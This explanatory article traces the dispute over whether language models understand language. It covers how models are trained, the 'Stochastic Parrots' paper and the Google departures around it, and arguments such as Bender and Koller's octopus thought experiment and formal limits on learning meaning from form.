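# Stochastic parrots or understanding: how evidence changed the dispute over language models

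## How language models work and what the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. They write fluent prose on almost any subject, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether such fluency shows understanding. Some hold that the models recombine patterns from their training text and understand none of it. Others hold that training has produced something that can at least partly be called understanding. Both camps agree on how engineers build the models, but they disagree about what the finished models do and what the word "understand" requires.

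### From text to numbers and back

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. A training program sets the weights by changing them slightly, over and over, in whichever direction reduces the network's error on a set of examples.

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and converts them to numbers. Tokens may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and the fragments may not match units of meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network receives only the identification numbers of those three tokens, which are 359, 71 and 66291.

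At the other end of the calculation the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. In notation, this is P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Take the unfinished sentence "Astrid Lindgren was born in", about the Swedish author of the Pippi Longstocking books. A model might return something like this (the figures are invented for illustration):

| Next token | Probability |
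|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.55 |
| Stockholm | 0.20 |
| the | 0.10 |
| Denmark | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.12 |

To write a text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chatbots commonly do. With the figures above, a hundred draws would give "Sweden" about 55 times, "Stockholm" about 20 times and "Denmark" about 3 times. Lindgren came from Vimmerby, a small town in southern Sweden, so only the first of these answers is true. The same model can therefore produce both a true sentence and a false one.

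Training uses the same probabilities. Suppose the training text continues with "Sweden". The model's penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, which is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. If the text had continued with "Denmark", the loss would have been −ln 0.03, or about 3.51. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token in the text slightly more probable next time, without checking whether the text is true.

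### Layers and activations

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. It first replaces each token's identification number with a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer then revises these vectors, and a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into each of them. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector might at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention may remove the animal features. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can connect "it" with "class".

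A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ for every text. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, each of the 48 layers produces 1,600 numbers per token, for a total of 76,800. Anyone with a copy of the model can read and change any of these numbers, but working out what they stand for is much harder because no engineer assigned them a meaning.

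### The stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text and computer code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The result is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

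Developers then train the base model further, starting with examples of requests paired with good answers, which teach it the format of a conversation. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's responses, and the training program shifts the weights towards the kind of response people preferred. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at, say, a mathematical problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The resulting models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer.

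Many models also train on images, and some on sound and video, which software converts into tokens. The term "language model" has therefore broadened. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) used it for any system trained only to predict strings of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to large transformers that process code, images and commands to other software as well as text. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and it does not automatically apply to the broader group.

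### Why the output does not reveal its source

Suppose a model completes the sentence about Lindgren with "Sweden". The same six words could result from any of three processes. The network may be reproducing a sentence that appeared many times in its training text. It may be applying a shallow statistical rule that Swedish-looking names go with Sweden, which would give the same answer for an invented person with such a name. Or training may have left in the network some representation of the fact about Lindgren herself, which would work just as well if the question were worded differently.

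Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to distinguish such cases in GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. To detect the shallow rules, they asked about people with invented names. A model cannot have memorised an invented person's birthplace, so a confident answer must come from something else, such as the look of the name. An answer counted as confident only if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question. Answers of the right type that fell short of this threshold counted as guesses. Answers counted as recall only if they were correct and confident, the subject was popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have probably learned about it, and neither the name nor the phrasing contained a clue to the answer.

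They then looked inside. In a method called causal tracing, the experimenter corrupts the network's activations for the subject of the sentence, restores them at one place at a time, and measures how far each restoration brings back the original answer. For genuine recall the important places lay in the middle layers. For guesses and shallow rules, late layers at the last token of the prompt played a critical part. (The middle layers also mattered for ordinary prose with no fact to recall, so activity there is no certificate of knowledge.)

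Specialists had been mixing these cases together. To study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, earlier researchers had used 1,209 completions because the model got them right. Saynova and colleagues re-examined these completions and judged that 510 probably relied on shallow rules, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. These figures depend on indirect measures such as Wikipedia page views, and the models are old. But the ambiguity remains in larger models, because they have room for both more memorised strings and better representations, and a correct answer could come from either.

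Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Allyson Ettinger, a linguist, tested BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. For "A robin is a ___" its top prediction was "bird". For "A robin is not a ___" its top two were "robin" and "bird". The first result looks like knowledge about robins, but the second makes it look more like word association that ignores "not". Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, thought this conclusion was too hasty. BERT's training favours likely words over true statements, and the two differ because people write more about what is odd than about what is obvious, so "pigs fly" may well appear in print more often than "pigs walk". A false completion is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the fact.

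The training procedure does not settle the dispute either. Pretraining minimises errors in next-token prediction, but Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model therefore only predicts tokens and cannot reason. Later stages of training pursue other goals, and the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe how the system works. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has led to territorial defence and social bonds. A simple objective can thus produce complicated mechanisms. Finding out whether it did so in language models requires tests on material that the training data cannot have contained, along with experiments on the models' activations.

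### The two sides

One sceptical argument holds that people use words to communicate about a world they share, and that a word has meaning because it is tied to something outside language. Pretraining gives a model only the observable form of language, meaning letters, words and their order. Bender (2026), the University of Washington linguist who has done most to shape this position, describes communication in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* as a joint activity in which listeners and readers work out what somebody intended. Readers do this by habit, even when a machine produced the text and nobody intended anything. On this view, the reader supplies the sense in a chatbot's answer, and talk of machines that "understand" misleads the public about what companies are selling. Other sceptics focus less on meaning than on performance, and point to models that do well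 on problems resembling their training data but fail when somebody changes the wording.

Their opponents accept that the training goal is simple and that most of the training data is text, but deny that this settles what a trained network can do. The world shaped what people wrote, and a network may predict their text better if its internal states keep track of grammar, facts and the situation under discussion. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do this. People on this side tend to regard understanding as a matter of degree, in humans as well as machines, so they do not take one failure where a person would succeed as proof that a model understands nothing. Many claim only, as Keller and Eisenmann do, that it is premature to dismiss machine understanding outright. Some go much further. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have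 human-level intelligence?*, that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

### The dispute in dates

- 2018: Researchers argued on Twitter about whether a model trained only on raw text can learn what a sentence means. Sebastian Ruder, summing up in his newsletter *Learning Meaning in NLP* (2018), took a middle position: predicting text gives some signal about meaning, but too little for a full notion of it.
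- July 2020: Bender and Koller presented the "octopus paper", named after its thought experiment, at the main conference in computational linguistics. They argued that meaning cannot be learned from form alone.
- 2021: Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the source of the dispute's best-known phrase.
- Late 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a specialists' argument became a public one.
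- 2025: Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that saw "sparks" of general intelligence in language models, at an event that the Computer History Museum described in *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025).
- February 2026: *Nature* published the comment by Chen and colleagues on the 2nd. Bender gave her lecture on the 10th.

Language models have changed a great deal over those eight years. As of December 2026, they often run inside a program that van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. The harness calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results of its actions, so the model can write and run code, search the web and complete long tasks without a person directing each step. Many models accept images as well as text, and the strongest have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

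## What people mean by "stochastic parrot"

A stochastic process is a random one in which some outcomes are more likely than others, such as a program drawing the next token from a model's list of probabilities. To parrot is to repeat without understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues combined the two words in the title of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of that paper is about other things, and people have since used the phrase for claims that are not in it.

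### The paper and its subject

Bender wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. They asked whether language models were becoming too big, starting with the emissions from training them. An earlier study had estimated that one training procedure for a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They objected that the people most exposed to climate change gain least from such models. They wrote that the Maldives would probably be under water by 2100, and that nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

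"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticizes how training data was collected. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, a discussion site where, according to a 2016 survey, 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another large collection removed every page containing a word from a list of about 400 "bad" words. This got rid of pornography, but it also suppressed the writing of gay communities, who use some of the same words in other ways. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document. Among other harms, it warns that people may not notice a mistranslation when the text is fluent, and it gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

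The passage that defines a stochastic parrot takes up five sentences of this fourteen-page paper. Outside the title and headings, the phrase occurs only twice. The second time is in a discussion of how to limit the harms of "LMs used as stochastic parrots" while keeping language models for speech recognition. The authors were thus already tying the phrase to one use of language models, generating text. That use was still unusual, and Bender recalled in an interview that the authors had felt "on thin ice" with this part of the paper (Bender, Costello and colleagues, *Unsafe AI for Education*, 2025). In late 2020 most language models were parts of transcription and translation systems, where they ranked candidate sentences whose content still came from a human speaker or writer.

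### The departures from Google

The paper was in the news three months before its publication. Both sides agree that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw it, Fortune (2020) reported. By Gebru's account, as summarised by Data Center Dynamics, she told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that otherwise she would resign after an appropriate time. Google answered that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her access to its systems. She described this as being fired by email. She told the Los Angeles Times (*Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, 2020) that Google's handling of the paper was "the most fundamental silencing".

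Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign", according to VentureBeat. He said that Gebru had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the deadline, instead of the standard two weeks, and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent to colleagues, which it considered inconsistent with its expectations of a manager. Gebru and members of her former team disputed that the paper fell below Google's standards. The two accounts of her exit differ mainly on whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as a resignation.

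Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. Costello and colleagues cite press reports that Google's alarm at the paper led to both dismissals. Mitchell appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with "The Aether" as her affiliation. Bender (2022) named three further contributors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in the slides for a talk also called *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The paper does not list them as authors.

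Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists a selection of the paper's press coverage. Seven of the articles appeared before the conference opened on 3 March 2021, and the first is headlined "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google." So many people probably knew the title as the name of a scandal before they could read the argument.

### The passage, clause by clause

The first sentence of the passage (pages 616–617) says that a language model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent", does not rest on a model of the world, and does not take account of what the reader is thinking. That sentence therefore contains at least two claims.

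One, the world-model claim, is that a language model's text does not draw on any internal model of the world. Researchers now use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the state and rules of some domain that the network uses to produce its output. Salvaggio (2026) reads the clause differently in *🎯🦜*, a blog post that goes through the passage sentence by sentence. He allows that a model may have a model "of *its own* world", built from the way people write, but on his reading it lacks contact with the state of our world. If a chatbot looks up a timetable and reports that a train has left, it has only received more text. This version of the claim is much harder to test, because finding a detailed representation of trains inside the network would not refute it.

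The reader's state of mind is part of the world, so the denial about readers belongs under the same label as the denial about the world. Salvaggio, who respects the paper, finds the denial about readers the hardest of the three to accept, because an industry now adjusts models to please an imagined reader, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The opening sentence also makes a social claim, that using language requires intentions and accountability that a program lacks. Engineers can build a larger system that steers a model towards a topic or style, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says in a footnote that this is not communicative intent. One way to tell the two apart, it suggests, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

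The next sentence justifies the denials on the grounds that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that the web is full of people sharing their thoughts with listeners, and answers that the text preserves the form of those exchanges without the intent behind them. This is still an inference from what went into training to what the finished network can contain, so Millière and Buckner's objection to inferences from the training goal applies here too.

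"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why a language model's text seems to make sense. Its example is a long answer by GPT-3 about the leader of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, complete with dates, military units and places. The paper calls such text "seemingly coherent" because people find coherence in a text by guessing at its writer's beliefs and intentions, even when the text has no writer. The reader claim is that the people who read a model's output supply the sense in it.

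The last sentence contains the phrase "stochastic parrot" and describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" seen in training, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine". This is the surface claim, that facts about which word forms tend to occur together can explain a model's output. The sentence adds that the system does this "without any reference to meaning", which expresses the meaning claim, that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what the text means. An earlier section of the paper supports the meaning claim with Bender and Koller's octopus argument.

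None of the five sentences mentions reasoning. The word appears once in the body of the paper, in a description of what some standard tests were designed to measure. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does say that models passed such tests by using superficial cues, which give right answers without the ability being tested. But other people attached a stronger claim to the phrase, that language models repeat reasoning they have seen and cannot reason about new problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, thinks that reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules, and has said that the phrase "vividly captures something real".

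### What would count against each claim

The six claims are open to evidence in very different degrees.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Surface claim | Right answers where the frequencies of word combinations in the training text favour a wrong one |
| Meaning claim | A system trained only on text that correctly matches words to things outside text, if that is what meaning is |
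| World-model claim | A representation of some situation inside the network, and a deliberate change to it that alters the text as predicted |
| Reasoning claim | Reliable solutions to problems unlike anything in the training data |
| Social claim | Nothing that a model writes, though a change in who answers for the text might |
| Reader claim | Output that does its job without a reader to interpret it |

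The surface claim depends on how much "probabilistic information" may include. In its narrowest form it describes an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that works by counting. To estimate the probability that a word *w* follows a string of words *v*, such a program divides the number of times *v* and *w* occur together by the number of times *v* occurs at all:

P(*w* | *v*) = count(*v w*) / count(*v*)

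Counting quickly stops working as the strings get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, different strings of five. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text held roughly 10¹¹ tokens, so nearly all possible strings never occurred in it, and a program that only counts would have no data on them. Bender and colleagues explain in the same section that n-gram models usually take in five words or fewer, whereas transformers handle much longer stretches.

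In its widest form, the surface claim applies to any network that learned from text and returns probabilities. That includes every language model, whatever it computes internally, so no experiment could count against the claim. In the narrower version worth testing, the network can generalise over word forms but represents nothing else.

The social claim has a different problem, which is that the test in the footnote depends on institutions. If an airline promises to honour whatever its chatbot tells customers, somebody becomes accountable for the truth of the text. By that test the situation has changed, even though the network is the same. The test may be the right one if using language is a matter of social standing, as some philosophers hold, but it leaves open what the network can do.

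Few dispute the modest form of the reader claim, that people see more in fluent text than is there. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), the page for an event where the authors looked back on the paper, lists an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient among the harms that had occurred since its publication. The strong form is that readers supply all the meaning. This is hard to reconcile with computer code that runs correctly or a mathematical proof that passes a proof-checking program, because neither result depends on a generous reading.

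### How the phrase outran the paper

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied the phrase to people when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender took the tweet as an attempt to belittle humans so that Altman could make bigger claims for his products. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". Bender's list of press coverage from around that time includes a *New Yorker* piece titled "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" and a *Wall Street Journal* article that described the phrase as a name for AI "That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent".

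By then, people often used the phrase as a verdict on AI in general. Bender told Costello and colleagues that people strongly attached to AI had taken it as an insult to the machines, and had then begun using it to insult other people. In slides for a later talk, Bender (2025) introduced the topic of dehumanisation with a question that applies the phrase to a person: "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?"

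People also meant different things by it. A taxonomy published in 2026 separates seven claims and gives a verdict on each:

| Name in the taxonomy | What the claim is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only follow statistics about which token comes after which | Refuted by the discovery of rich internal representations |
| Unreasoning | Models lack the inner operations that make up reasoning | Arguably true of GPT-3, and increasingly hard to defend |
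| Optimisation artefact | Apparent competence is a brittle pattern that training left behind and will collapse on unfamiliar material | Weakening as models improve |
| Frozen knowledge | Models cannot update their beliefs, since their weights are fixed | Wrong, since models use new information in the prompt and in external storage |
| Social-normative | Reasoning means giving reasons that one can be held to | Defensible, but about status and not about ability |
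| Teleological | Reasoning needs goals, and models have none | Refuted if it is a claim about behaviour |
| Spiritual | Models lack consciousness, a soul or some other ingredient beyond computation | Beyond the reach of evidence |

The Markovian claim is the narrow form of the surface claim, and the social-normative claim is close to the social claim. The unreasoning and optimisation-artefact claims are two ways of developing the reasoning claim. The table has no row for the meaning claim or the reader claim, which is a serious gap because most of the argument in the 2021 passage depends on them. One reader of the taxonomy similarly commented that it leaves out the connection between words and the things they are about. The taxonomy also treats the paper's definition as a description of a Markov chain, which ignores the paper's discussion of the difference between n-gram models and transformers.

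The taxonomy comes with the charge that, because nobody defined "stochastic parrot" precisely, critics who lose the argument over one claim can move to another without admitting it, and people who disagree can appear to agree. There is good evidence for the second part. Bender and Mitchell, who both co-wrote the paper, have diverged: Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna described chatbots in a 2025 book as "souped-up autocomplete", while Mitchell co-wrote a paper that year that treats autonomous AI agents as capable enough to be dangerous. But a difference between two critics doesn't show that either has changed claims. The first part would require evidence of the same person giving up one claim and putting forward another under the same name. The taxonomy includes the caveat that such shifts may not be intentional.

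### Whether a description can be false

Bender still defends the phrase. She told Costello and colleagues that people use "stochastic parrot" as an insult to mean that something has no thoughts of its own, but that it is not an insult when applied to a language model, "because it's just a description". On 30 June 2026, she said in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the phrase described what text generators do and was not an insult.

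In the same year, Mitchell narrowed what the phrase covers in a clarification titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". She applies it to language models but not to the AI systems that companies build around them. She adds that the models do not repeat their training text word for word but parrot smaller spans, chosen by how probable each is as a continuation. Bender would object to the sentence "AI is a stochastic parrot" because she denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies (Bender 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Even Salvaggio, writing on his site Cybernetic Forests, has backed away from the parrot frame for systems of AI agents.

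The phrase is easier to defend if it applies only to a bare text predictor. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) objects that people coined it for models fresh from pretraining, which are nothing like the ones in use today. Under the narrow definition, somebody who calls a current chatbot a stochastic parrot still has to show that the later training and the surrounding software make no difference.

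A phrase intended as a description can still be false, as "This bird is a parrot" is false of a crow. The part of the defining sentence about how a language model works can be wrong in the same way. In the interview, Bender also used the phrase to mean that a language model has no inner life, a meaning that is not in the 2021 passage. That may well be true, but it would need separate support, since a system without experiences could still have a world model or solve new problems. A person who would keep the phrase whatever a model turned out to do is using it to set a rule for what may count as language or thought, rather than to describe the model.

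One of Bender's own explanations of the phrase can be tested with exam scores. She said in a lecture that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", as reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. On an exam of 100 questions with four possible answers each, someone guessing blindly would get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or roughly 4.3. A score of 90 would be 15 standard deviations above that. Language models have reached about 90% on broad exams of this kind since 2024, so the statement is false if taken literally. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, but an answer recalled from memory isn't correct by chance either.

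Bender may only mean that training does not aim at truth, and that true sentences are a by-product. This is a fair account of pretraining, but the by-product can still be reliable. Most people who write down where Astrid Lindgren was born write "Sweden" because she was born there, so a model that predicts their text well will tend to get the fact right. This milder claim also does not fit reasoning models, because part of their training rewards answers that a program has verified as correct.

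## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning rests on the 2020 octopus paper, in which Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They call this a priori because they think it follows from what form and meaning are, and so can be known without testing a model.

### Definitions and premises

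Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use language to convey. M is the set of all pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. If e is "Open the window!", i may be the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

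Intents are always about something outside language, which can be a physical thing, a bank account, a computer's file system or an imaginary world in the speaker's head. Bender and Koller distinguish the intent from the conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", the name conventionally refers to a French emperor, but the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. These meanings also depend on something outside language, because they need some interpretation, such as a way of checking a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

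The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone carry too little signal for a learner to work out what they are connected with.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion does not follow without the premise about too little signal, since learners often work out things that their data does not contain. The premise is easy to overlook because it sounds like a repetition of the one before it. The blogger Gyges overlooks it in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calling the argument circular because it defines meaning as something outside language and then observes that the data is all language. That definition does settle that meaning is not in the data, but it leaves open whether a learner could infer meaning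 from the data.

This argument has two predecessors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that nothing in it does. He assumed that rules for handling symbols could produce perfect answers. Bender and Koller deny this for a system that has learned from form alone, and predict that it would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so their argument, unlike Searle's, has consequences for what models can do. The other predecessor is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. This is the problem of how symbols come to be connected with the things they are about. He illustrated it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every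 definition leads only to more Chinese.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about learners in general, because a language model takes in far more words than a child hears and may learn differently.

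### The octopus and the Java programs

In the paper's best-known passage, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

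O may pass as B while A writes about her day. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it may have noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" So O sends the same reply. Bender and Koller argue that if A is satisfied, it is because she has supplied the meaning herself, an early statement of the reader claim. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller think O would fail to pass as B at this point.

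In their other example, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data includes the code but not what happens when a computer runs it. Somebody then gives the model a program and asks for the program's output. The "intent" of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a system that had learned the meaning of Java could answer. In a version for English, the training data also includes a large collection of photographs that nothing connects with the text, and the model is asked how many dogs in one of them are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are "ridiculous" given what the model has to learn from, and say that this is their point.

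### Traces of meaning in text

Other researchers found a flaw in the Java example before the paper came out. GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works, typically by asserting that a function returns a certain output for a certain input. The training data therefore does contain inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller concede this in the paper, but answer that the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that such a learner would have "partial grounding" in addition to form.

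Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* explains how a model could learn something about what code computes from text alone. Suppose a file defines a function called `square` and later contains the unfinished line `assertEquals(square(7),`. The next token is 49. A model trained to predict tokens has to complete many such lines, and when it hasn't seen a line before, working out the answer is a good way to predict it. Ordinary code also contains less obvious clues about arithmetic. For example, programs that pick an item from a list nearly always use a number smaller than the list's length.

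Michael makes the same point about English with a sequel to the octopus story. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word lies between light and dark, between warm and cool, and between saturated and washed out, without knowing what any of those words refer to. O then climbs ashore, and A points out examples of light, dark, warm and the rest. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown O anything lavender. Michael's answer to the question of where O learned the word is "partly underwater, and partly on land". (Researchers have since run experiments on colour words with real models, which belong with the evidence on world models.)

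Bender partly accepted this. In the online chat at the 2020 conference, she wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle combine it with the patterns in text and get "a long ways". If so, the premise that text contains too little signal is true only of the toehold, and the dispute is about how small the toehold can be. Michael suspects it can be quite small, perhaps no more than a general tendency built into the learning method, such as a preference for simple regularities.

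Sceptics have two replies. The first, which Michael also raises, is that text mixes facts with the habits of the people who write it. If programmers mostly test their functions on convenient numbers, a learner that cannot run code may be unable to separate the rules of Java from the habits of programmers. The second comes from the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine English\*, a language with the grammar of English but a wildly different interpretation. Everything else about the training text stays the same, including its statistics, so a model trained on English\* would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that the model is sensitive to the statistics and not to what anybody can understand by the words.

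The statistics probably could not stay the same if the words changed meaning. People write "the ice melted" more often than "the ice barked" because of what ice is like. For every such frequency to stay the same, the things that English\* speakers talk about would have to be related to each other just as the things in our world are. A model that had learned those relations would know a great deal about both worlds and would lack only the toehold, which is the information about which world it was in.

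### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the argument about unit tests into mathematics. They gave an imaginary learner better information than any real model gets. It can consult an oracle, a source that always answers correctly, and ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

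ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here e and e′ are the expressions, κ is the text around them, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that text. The oracle stands for everything a learner could gather from unlimited assertions. It reveals whether two values are equal, but not what they are.

The learner uses two programs. The first, μ, can query the oracle a finite number of times and turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, has no access to the oracle. It takes two representations and a context, and decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If δ is always right, the learner "emulates" the meaning of the language.

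Success depends on what Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency, which means that each expression has the same value wherever it makes sense. Simple sums are an example, because 2+2 has the value 4 in every longer sum. A learner can always succeed on such a language by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and representing each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. With the ten digits and a plus sign, the list starts with the empty string at position 0, followed by "0" at position 1, "1" at position 2 and so on. For "2+2" the oracle rejects everything up to "3" and accepts "4", which is at position 5. "1+3" also gets a 5 and "2+3" gets a 6, so δ only has to compare the numbers.

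Real programming languages lack this property, since a name such as x can stand for 2 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of tiny Python programs for which no method works. Each contains a function, leq(), that returns True if a number n is smaller than a number M. The learner can read n, which differs between programs, but does not know M, which is the same in all of them and may be infinite. The learner must decide in which programs leq() equals True.

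Suppose the learner asks the oracle about n = 1, n = 50 and n = 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. At least two possibilities remain:

| n | leq() if M is infinite | leq() if M is 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True |
| 50 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | True | False |

The oracle's answers were the same in both cases, so μ produced the same representations, and δ must give the same verdict about n = 1,001, which is wrong in one of the cases. Asking more questions does not help, because M can always be just above the largest n the learner tried. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not always provide enough signal, which strengthens Bender and Koller's position on code. They expect natural language to be harder still, but say they have proved nothing about it.

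The result is correct, but it supports the sceptics less than the paper's title suggests. The learner fails only because it has to be right about infinitely many values of n. If n could not exceed a million, it could learn all it needs in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The obstacle also has little to do with text. A programmer who could run all these programs but not look up M would see the same answers and be just as stuck after any finite number of runs. People, like the learner, have only finitely many examples from which to cover infinitely many cases.

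The positive half of the result also has limits. A learner that represents "2+2" and "4" by the same number has learned that they are equal, but not what four is, so this kind of emulation falls far short of meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Real models also have no oracle. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes training models of the GPT-2 and RoBERTa type only on expressions from an artificial language of logic. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values. When the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same, performance dropped substantially. So some real networks do learn values from form alone, at least in a small artificial language, and they struggled roughly where the mathematics suggested they would.

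### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

A different objection is that Bender and Koller start from the wrong account of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word gets most of its meaning from its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to other concepts. One of their examples is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, make them too small to see, or keep track of them entirely online. Intelligent ants might use scents. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, yet people recognise them as stamps because each is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it gets delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, they also changed what people could do with stamps, without anyone having to relearn the word.

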